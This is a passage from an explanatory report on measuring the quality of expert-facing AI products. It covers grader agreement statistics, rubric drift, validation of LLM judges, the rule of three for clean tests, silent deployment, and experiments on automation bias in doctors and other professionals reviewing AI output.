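| Which cases go to whom | One or two early gut signs alone: the bedside nurse. Two or more with signs of infection: a doctor or the charge nurse. Any late sign: a doctor, at once. Missing or conflicting entries: the bedside nurse, who examines the baby before approving the draft. | Run past cases, including false alarms and missed ones, and calculate escalation recall and precision. |

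The row on evidence does the most to make the nurse's check effective. The chart includes the baby's colour, activity and general appearance only if somebody has entered them, so a nurse at the bedside can have information that the AI lacks. If the screen shows only the draft and the chart entries it was based on, the nurse can check whether the AI read the chart correctly but may not notice that the chart is out of date.

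The routing row has to balance recall against precision. Militello notes that each early sign is likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay, usually for a harmless reason. A product that called a doctor for every one would have excellent escalation recall but very poor precision, and the doctors would soon learn to ignore it. A single early sign therefore stays with the nurse. The override rules are uneven because an unnecessary call takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, while wrongly dismissing a late sign could be fatal.

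The time limit is the easiest entry to overlook. Nurses in the study called a doctor partly so that feeds could stop while someone examined the baby. A draft that says "keep watching" and waits in a queue until after the next feed has already influenced care, because a nurse who corrects it then can no longer prevent that feed. The team may have to deliver drafts earlier, or have the product warn the nurse that a feed is due and the assessment is still unapproved.

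The team should expect to revise the table, since experts' criteria change as they grade outputs. Use can also reveal needed changes, and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, changed the design of its AI assistant after seeing how clinicians used it. The table already has a gap, because Militello's three rules don't cover a baby who has signs of infection, either alone or with one early gut sign. An experienced nurse could probably say within a minute who should see such a baby, but if nobody asks, the developer who writes the routing code will have to decide.

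## Measurement studies: expert criteria, agreement and automated grading

The tests in the requirements table depend on past cases where somebody has already decided the right answer. For example, a team can't calculate escalation recall until experts have said which cases needed escalation. To get those answers, experts grade a sample of real outputs, settle their disagreements and write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading an output. The team then tests an LLM judge against the experts, fixes the product, retests it on unseen cases and finally runs it silently on live ones. A measurement error at almost any of these steps can make the product look safer than it is, and a manager who believes the figures has less reason to pay for careful review.

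### Sampling real cases

The loop starts with a sample of ordinary outputs, because experts' stories don't show how often each error occurs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sample from a Californian hospital system. For two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It produced 7,545 notes, and the physicians graded 356 of them for omissions, invented content, wrongly included material and bias. They also rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. Omissions were the most common error, found in 18% of the graded notes. Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error that the physician considered a serious or imminent risk, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan.

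At that rate, a clinic that checked only 20 notes would have about a one in three chance of finding no serious error. Larger samples are hard to get, though. Although entering a grade took a median of 38 seconds, most physicians graded fewer than the 20 notes requested. They were volunteers who graded notes from their own visits, and no one else checked the grades. A physician who has forgotten a patient's remark about weight loss won't notice that the note omits it, so the true share of omissions may be higher.

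A product team will also want extra rare, dangerous cases, such as babies with a late sign of bowel disease. It should grade these separately, because mixing them into the random sample would distort the error rate.

### Independent grading and Cohen's kappa

Two experts should grade each output without seeing each other's grades, since otherwise the second grade may partly echo the first. The obvious measure of agreement is the share of outputs to which they give the same grade, but this can mislead badly when errors are rare. Suppose two lawyers grade the same 100 draft clauses:

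| | Lawyer B: acceptable | Lawyer B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: acceptable | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Lawyer A: wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 clauses. But each lawyer accepts 94% of clauses, so they would agree on most of them even if they handed out their grades at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance, then

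kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E).

Here E = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872, so kappa = 0.0128 / 0.1128, or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance. In the table, at least one lawyer called 11 of the clauses wrong, but both called only one of them wrong. A team that trained an LLM judge on either lawyer's grades would be teaching it one person's idea of an error.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the experts are bad at the job, however, because kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. If two experts each spot 80% of wrong outputs, object to 3% of right ones and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is about 0.61 when half the outputs are wrong and about 0.27 when 2% are. It is safer to publish the whole table of the experts' judgments than either summary figure.

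HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how language models answer health questions, is a much larger example. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria for each. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a part of the dataset in which 186 of the physicians judged responses against 34 shared criteria. Each of the 29,511 cases paired one response with one criterion, and nearly all had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. On OpenAI's measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

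Agreement on more than three-quarters of cases is less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. A grader that marked every case as met would have matched about 77% of their labels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4 if every case is treated as having two graders.

Replacing an unusually strict or lenient physician would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most erratic graders, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

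### Settling disagreements

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, when the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. So before asking a third expert to break a tie, a team should check whether the first two had the information they needed. If the patient's age was missing, adding it and asking for new grades will help more than a third opinion.

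This won't remove most disagreement, since the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of its variation. When two experts still disagree, they can discuss the case and a third can decide if they don't reach agreement, but the team should keep the original grades. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that collapsing them into a single correct answer makes it impossible to tell a mistaken model from one that sided with a minority of physicians. The team also shouldn't drop every contested case, because the remaining reference set will be easier than the real work. If two well-informed experts still disagree about a case, it may be one the product should escalate.

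### Writing the rubric, and criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people can't write a complete rubric before they start grading. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, turns them into automatic checks and picks the checks that best match the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The supplied task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but discovered those criteria by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift.

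Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant gave bad grades to outputs that no longer seemed bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another, who had started with the suggested criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

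People can change criteria this way because they have learned something, but moving from "all" to "most" because the model keeps failing lowers the standard to fit the product. This does no harm when the outputs are tweets, but it could be fatal with a criterion such as "every dose matches the chart". A team should write down why it changed a criterion and regrade the earlier outputs under the new wording. The study's participants were developers who spent about an hour on a low-stakes task, so the study can't show how quickly a doctor's or lawyer's criteria would settle.

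Later studies give less reason to assume that drift improves grading. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers grew more familiar with the criteria over successive rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. They tended to trust answers with many references, regardless of the references' quality. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The reliability of the overall rating was about 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance, but individual ratings changed by much more, in both directions.

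The researchers also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings. Its new ideas seemed to get better ratings in the second round, but the gain disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each person's rating of the unchanged idea had shifted. Judging a research idea is far more subjective than checking a dose, so the size of the effect may be different for tasks like that. The method is easy to copy. A team can slip a few old outputs into each grading round, and if the grades for those outputs change, some of the product's apparent improvement comes from the graders.

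Experts also leave things out of a rubric because they never think to look for them. Of the ten scientists who tried the error list of Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only one noticed invented citation details without it, after seeing a mistake in their own name. If a team builds a reference set from unaided grades, outputs with fabricated citations will enter it as correct answers. Developers can help find such omissions. When the list was first drawn up, 14 error codes came only from developers, 15 only from experts, and 20 from both.

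Expert-written criteria seem to be worth their cost in at least some settings. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of LLM judges by about 27%. A team can test any rubric, expert-written or not, separately from the judge. *RubricCraft* (2026) holds the judge fixed and counts how often the rubric passes answers that should fail and fails answers that should pass.

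### Testing an LLM judge

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested rubrics and an LLM judge together in a working product. Most of them work for, or graded notes for, Canvas Medical, which makes the AI scribe they studied. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases. For each case, a clinician picked the best and worst of three to five AI notes and wrote criteria to capture the difference. An LLM scored both notes three times with the rubric, and the team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score exceeded the worst note's highest.

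Slightly over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed (3,060). That is low, because telling the best note from the worst should be relatively easy. Some of the failures may be harmless, since one clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". The accepted rubrics cost about $29.50 each in clinicians' time, while a language model could write one for two cents.

In later versions of the product, the model's cheap rubrics seemed to agree with clinicians' rubrics about as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. The researchers ranked ten outputs per case with each rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Over the first four versions, the typical tau was 0.47–0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34–0.44 between a clinician's rubric and the model's. Over the last three,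 the figures were 0.38–0.43 and 0.42–0.46. Much of this convergence came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other, as the notes improved and became harder to rank.

Another problem is that the same kind of LLM scorer applied every rubric, including the clinicians'. If it misses a type of error, the rankings from both sources will be wrong in the same way and still agree. Its scores hardly changed when it regraded a note, but it could be making the same mistake each time.

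Comparing a judge's verdicts with experts' own is more informative. HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each of "met" and "not met", then averages the two results, so ticking "met" every time would score about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves under the same calculation.

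So these judges are reasonable substitutes for one more physician on this task. But most of the data consists of easy cases on which everyone agrees, so we can learn little about the contested ones from an overall score. The choice of judge also changes the product's score, so scores from different judges shouldn't be compared directly. In *MeditronFO*, the new grader gave one model a higher score at its lowest reasoning effort than OpenAI's grader had given it at its highest.

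Omissions seem to be much harder for LLM judges. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to pick out incomplete answers to patients' questions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing would give 0.5. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one setup that they considered circular. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

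When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed about what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge wanted warnings about pre-eclampsia and other complications. A team that acted on the judge's reason would not have fixed the problem the clinician found.

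Better prompts mostly changed how often the judges flagged answers as incomplete. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B graded examples and a set of steps to follow, its F1 for finding incomplete answers on the HealthBench data rose from 0.42 to 0.75, but its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. In signal detection terms, the prompts changed its threshold without improving its sensitivity. A team that looked only at F1 would have thought the judge had improved. The HealthBench labels came from GPT-4.1 applying physicians' criteria, so they are not purely clinical judgments. On the other dataset, which clinicians annotated directly, no judge scored above 0.56. All three models are well behind the current frontier, and a newer judge might do better.

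A simple test can show whether an LLM judge's verdict depends on the answer it is grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers to HealthBench questions, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, it changed its verdict correctly in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These rates don't show how a current judge would perform, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small and old model and some of the machine-written reversals may have been faulty. But any team can repeat the test in an afternoon by planting a known error in outputs that its experts have approved.

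### Fixing the product and retesting it

After each fix, the team reruns the reference set, as the MYCIN team did with its old cases. Zhou points out that this is necessary even when the product's code has not changed, because the model's supplier may have updated the model. But the reference set gradually loses its value as evidence of safety. The developers have been fixing the product until it passes those cases, so they need a second set that they have not seen.

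The number of cases also matters. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe how their company used HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, to develop a medical assistant. The benchmark contains 525 cases chosen from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. One change to the assistant raised its score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 points on all 525. Another change raised the score by 3.1 points on 128 cases but lowered it by 1.65 on the full set. The final version scored 62.7%, compared with 59.0% for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. This lead is too small to be decisive, and the developers had tested successive versions on the same 525 cases.

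The largest single gain came from fixing the test software. It had been passing only the user's last message to the assistant, although 22% of the cases had earlier messages that mattered. Supplying the whole conversation raised the score from 61.0% to 66.0% without any change to the assistant.

On the same benchmark, answers written by physicians scored 43.7%, well below the models. A points-based rubric can reward an answer for covering many topics, most of which a busy doctor may leave out on purpose, so the gap doesn't establish that the models are safer than doctors. OpenAI does adjust the scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. HealthBench's scoring also lets points for good content offset penalties, so an answer with a dangerous error can still score fairly well. *ClinConsensus* instead requires an answer to reach a threshold of coverage. For a release decision, a team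 should count harmful outputs separately from the average score.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose the experts grade 100 unseen outputs and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of finding none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. When p is small, this rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 100 outputs, it gives an upper limit of about 3%.

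| Cases graded, none harmful | True rate could still be as high as | Harmful outputs per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A hospital that can tolerate one harmful output in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 clean cases, not 250, before it can release a product without review. With 250, it might still release the product if a clinician checks every draft, but that decision depends on what share of errors the clinicians catch. If hurried reviewers catch 40%, as in the earlier example, they miss 72 of every 120 harmful drafts.

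The limits in the table are also optimistic. They hold only if the cases are a random sample of those the product will meet and the graders notice every harmful output. If the graders notice only 80%, the limit for 250 cases rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. With an LLM judge that notices only 40%, it rises to 3%. The rule also applies separately to each group of patients. If 25 of the 250 cases were children, the rate of harmful outputs among children could be as high as about 12%.

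A single harmful output among the 250 raises the limit to about 1.9%. If the team fixes that output, it has to draw new cases to calculate a new limit. The rule no longer applies to the original 250, even if they all pass on a rerun, because the team has changed the product to fit them.

### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, the product processes live cases but the people deciding them never see its output. This exposes it to late laboratory results, half-finished records and busy days, which a reference set may lack. For the newborn-unit product, it would show whether drafts would have arrived before the next feed and how many cases the product would have escalated each day, so that the hospital can check whether it has enough doctors to take them. It also lets the team estimate how often experts err on their own, as does the share of cases decided without a draft.

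Reviewing only the cases where the AI and the expert differ would miss every case that both got wrong. Suppose they differ on 160 of 2,000 cases. A panel can examine all 160, but it should also examine a random sample of the other 1,840. If it checks 150 of those and finds no errors, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that the rate of shared errors could still be as high as 2%, or about 37 cases.

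The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output contains an urgent warning that the clinicians have missed. Withholding the warning to protect the experiment would be hard to defend, so someone outside the treating team may have to watch for missed warnings and record each time they step in.

Silent deployment can't show how reviewers will behave once they see the drafts. In Taylor and colleagues' live pilot, 960 notes had editing records, and physicians left 14.9% of them unchanged. Some of those notes were surely fine, since 68% of the graded notes had no recorded problems, but the editing records can't show whether anyone read the unchanged notes. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a part of the workflow that needs its own validation.

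### When experts agree and are wrong

All of this work measures whether a product satisfies experts, and experts can agree on something false. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench on this point, because HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to medical evidence, and generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines. Its criteria are easier to trace to a source, but panels of experts write guidelines too, and many questions that reach an expert-facing product aren't covered by any guideline.

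Where outcomes are available, a team can check the AI's and reviewers' judgments against them, for example by finding out whether the baby developed the disease, whether an appeal overturned the refused claim, or whether a court enforced the clause. This can reveal errors that the AI and every reviewer share, which measuring agreement between graders cannot do.

Outcomes have their own problems. Some are known only years later, and some are never known because nobody appeals or sues. Others depend on expert judgement themselves. For example, a pathologist has to read a biopsy to determine whether a patient has cancer. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, and 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities. In another study they cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice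 gave the same reading only 53% of the time.

An outcome can also depend on the decision the team wants to grade. If a nurse raises the alarm, a doctor stops the feeds and the baby stays well, the record looks the same whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. The team still needs experts to judge those cases, preferably experts who don't know the outcome.

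## Experiments on whether experts notice wrong AI output

Experiments can show how experts respond to a wrong output, which silent deployment cannot. The researchers know which outputs are wrong, and have often planted the errors themselves. Most participants so far have been doctors. The results can replace the made-up figure in the residual-error example for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch.

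### Radiologists and suggested scores

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks, and the radiologists had to assign a category themselves. All ten suggestions in the first set were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. In the second set, 12 of the 40 were wrong.

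When the suggestion was correct, readers at every level of experience got about 80% of the mammograms right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers got 19.8% right, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. Even the very experienced group did 37 points worse with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. The 11 inexperienced readers were near-beginners who had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging.

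The experiment had no unaided readings. Some of those 12 mammograms may have been hard enough to score that the readers would have got them wrong even without the AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of those scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%.

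This is more encouraging than the mammography result, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the very experienced group probably had three people. The error was also easier to check, since a mark shows the reader where to look. Experience seems to protect reviewers more on some tasks than on others.

### Physicians and flawed language model advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations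 for three cases.

Physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on people who read the bad advice was probably larger.

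Every participant in the trial had 20 hours of AI training, and a large effect remained. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't support the conclusion in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) that the training made no difference. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that more closely resembles most expert-facing products. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the doctors could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20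 doctors missed each flawed draft, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

So these doctors caught about a third of the errors, less than the 40% assumed for hurried reviewers in the residual-error example. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that they sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the flawed drafts, they must have edited roughly a quarter without fixing the error. A product team that counts any edit as proof of review would count those drafts as successful reviews.

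Ashoo also describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians had to spot hallucinations, meaning invented content, in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of them found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

### Learning from cases that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers learn an AI's weaknesses by working with it, in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. A label, supposedly from an AI, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, but both groups responded identically. After each decision about whether to give the drug, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

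In the first experiment, 70% of the patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average was 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones. If a physician had treated the 30 "low" patients as often as the "high" ones, about five more of them would have recovered.

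In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The label also affected the evidence that could have shown that it was wrong. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "high" patients, and roughly 16 of them recovered. About five of the roughly seven untreated patients also recovered. The two recovery rates were the same, but anyone who remembered the recoveries without comparing the rates would have credited the drug.

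The physicians had only the label and the outcomes, whereas a doctor in a clinic also has the patient's history, test results and colleagues to consult. Vinas and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, so relying on it at first was reasonable. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. Still, the task was simpler than clinical work and the feedback was immediate, which should have made learning easier. A product team probably shouldn't wait for reviewers to notice a faulty category from individual cases. It can calculate the outcomes for each category and show them to the reviewers.

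### Errors the doctor would have made anyway

When a doctor gives the same wrong answer as the AI, the doctor might have made that mistake alone, because some cases are misleading. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses that the doctor could not see.

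The researchers planted no errors, but the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it and 47 of the 120 where they could not. Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 cases (57%) when the suggestion was visible and 19 of the 47 (40%) when it was not. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore probably have happened even if doctors had not seen them, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

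When the AI's suggestion was correct, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 82% of cases if they saw it and 64% if they did not. Showing a suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong. Doctors who could tell good suggestions from bad ones would have moved much further towards the good ones. These are raw differences from a small study, but they suggest that the doctors gave the AI more weight without judging its individual suggestions any better.

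If every first diagnosis that matched a correct suggestion was itself correct, the counts also imply that doctors who saw a wrong suggestion got the diagnosis right in 6 of 51 cases (12%), compared with 14 of 47 (30%) for doctors who did not see it.

The assistant helped overall, because it was right more often than wrong. After adjustment, doctors included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI, up from 62.3% without it. They gained about 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases but did about eight points worse with the AI in the easiest quarter. The researchers treat this breakdown as exploratory because they used the unaided doctors' results to rank cases by difficulty.

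There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. The company that makes the assistant is among the listed affiliations, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and the tool ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But a team can make the same comparison by having its experts decide a random share of cases without seeing the AI's draft. The team can then estimate automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation in place of one's own check of the evidence, from how much more often experts make the same mistakes as the AI when they see its draft than when they don't. This allows for hard cases, which experts might get wrong even without the AI.

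### Lawyers and other professions

Comparable experiments with practising lawyers appear to be rare. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a survey of 380 law students in India. Students who had encountered invented citations said they checked AI output more often. That is plausible, but self-reported checking is weak evidence of which errors people catch. The paper calls for research with practising advocates and judges. It also found that models often gave confident but wrong answers about recent changes in statutes, with an error rate of up to 31.7%, so outdated law would be a sensible error to plant in a test for lawyers.

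*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) has a useful design for testing whether reviewers notice wrong AI output. Participants reported illegal online content and had to choose the legal provision it broke. The researchers sometimes made the AI suggest a closely related but wrong provision, and sometimes a plainly irrelevant one. A lawyer would probably notice an irrelevant provision but might miss a closely related one, so a test containing only obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are. The study's task, reporting a post to a platform, is still very different from signing off a contract or a court filing.

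*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Experts may therefore put less effort into checking an AI as it improves. Figures from radiology may not apply to auditors or claims reviewers, who work with different kinds of evidence and have different reasons to object.

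### When the AI is better than its reviewer

All the experiments so far test what happens when the AI is wrong. Critics of expert review point to cases where the AI is right and the reviewer changes its answer. As the residual-error example showed, these needless changes can outnumber the corrections when the AI makes few errors.

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people working with AI to people and AI working alone. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the combination did better than either alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

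*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes an example from the 2024 analysis in which people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. If people corrected a third of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred answers, they must also have replaced 13 of its 73 correct answers with wrong ones to end up at 69%.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss appeared in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains, and that studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. The newest evidence shows a loss again. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell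 curve, the average combined result is at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

The second figure is less reliable than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of the results can't show whether the person added anything to the AI's answer. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular product. And the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

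There is also evidence that experts working with a good AI can do worse than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports scores of 76% with GPT-4, 74% without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to better answers, which is the opposite failure to the one in Qazi and colleagues' trial, where physicians accepted too much. A reviewer could easily show both failures on different cases.

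In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that 61 US federal judges had taken earlier, about which state's law applies to a hypothetical car accident. GPT-5 made no errors, while the judges departed from the correct outcome significantly more often. By the test's definition of correct, a judge who overrode GPT-5 would always have been wrong. But the test also varied how sympathetic the parties were, and some people may want judges to give weight to that. The case also had a settled answer and required no fact-finding, which takes up much of a lawyer's work.

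Even a perfect method for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's may add little accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and the human right on only 8.9% of items, so choosing perfectly could have added at most 8.9 points to the AI's accuracy. Simply combining the two judgments added 0.4 points. The possible gain will probably shrink for many tasks as models improve.

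Experts may still have a useful role. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the theory of learning to defer, although the finding was exploratory. Most of these experiments also give the person and the AI the same information, so they leave out what an expert learns directly from the patient or client.

### Rare and grave errors

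Defenders of review reply that its purpose is to stop a few disasters, which barely affect average accuracy. Review can reduce harm even when it lowers accuracy. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and gets 200 wrong. Ten of those errors are grave, and each does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones. Reviewers correct 60 ordinary errors and six grave ones, but introduce 100 new ordinary errors. The number of errors rises from 200 to 234, so accuracy falls, but the harm, counted in ordinary errors, drops from 1,190 to 630.

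In this invented example, catching one grave error would be enough to make review worthwhile, leaving aside the time reviewers spend. If a reviewer introduced one grave error, it would cancel that benefit.

Averages can also hide a reviewer's weakness. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. If 1% of suggestions were wrong, their overall accuracy would be 81.9%, and a manager who saw only that number would see almost no sign of the problem.

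So the critics can't settle the question with pooled averages. But the reply also needs evidence that reviewers catch grave errors, and there is little so far. The junior clinicians in the study that Ashoo describes were no better at finding hallucinations when more was at stake. Most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed drafts with potentially harmful content. Experts would probably notice some grave errors more easily, such as a tenfold overdose, because the result looks absurd. But a plausible dose of the wrong drug is just as dangerous and looks ordinary. A team that justifies review by the disasters it prevents should plant dangerous errors that look plausible and count how many its reviewers catch.

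### How far the laboratory results carry over

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in a finished product.

| Experiment | Share of AI output that was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% (12 of 40 mammograms after the first set) | The same readers on mammograms with correct suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% (3 of 6 cases) for the group with flawed advice | Other physicians with unchanged advice |
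| Biro and colleagues | 22% (4 of 18 drafts) | None |
| Vinas and colleagues | All labels were uninformative | The drug's true effect |
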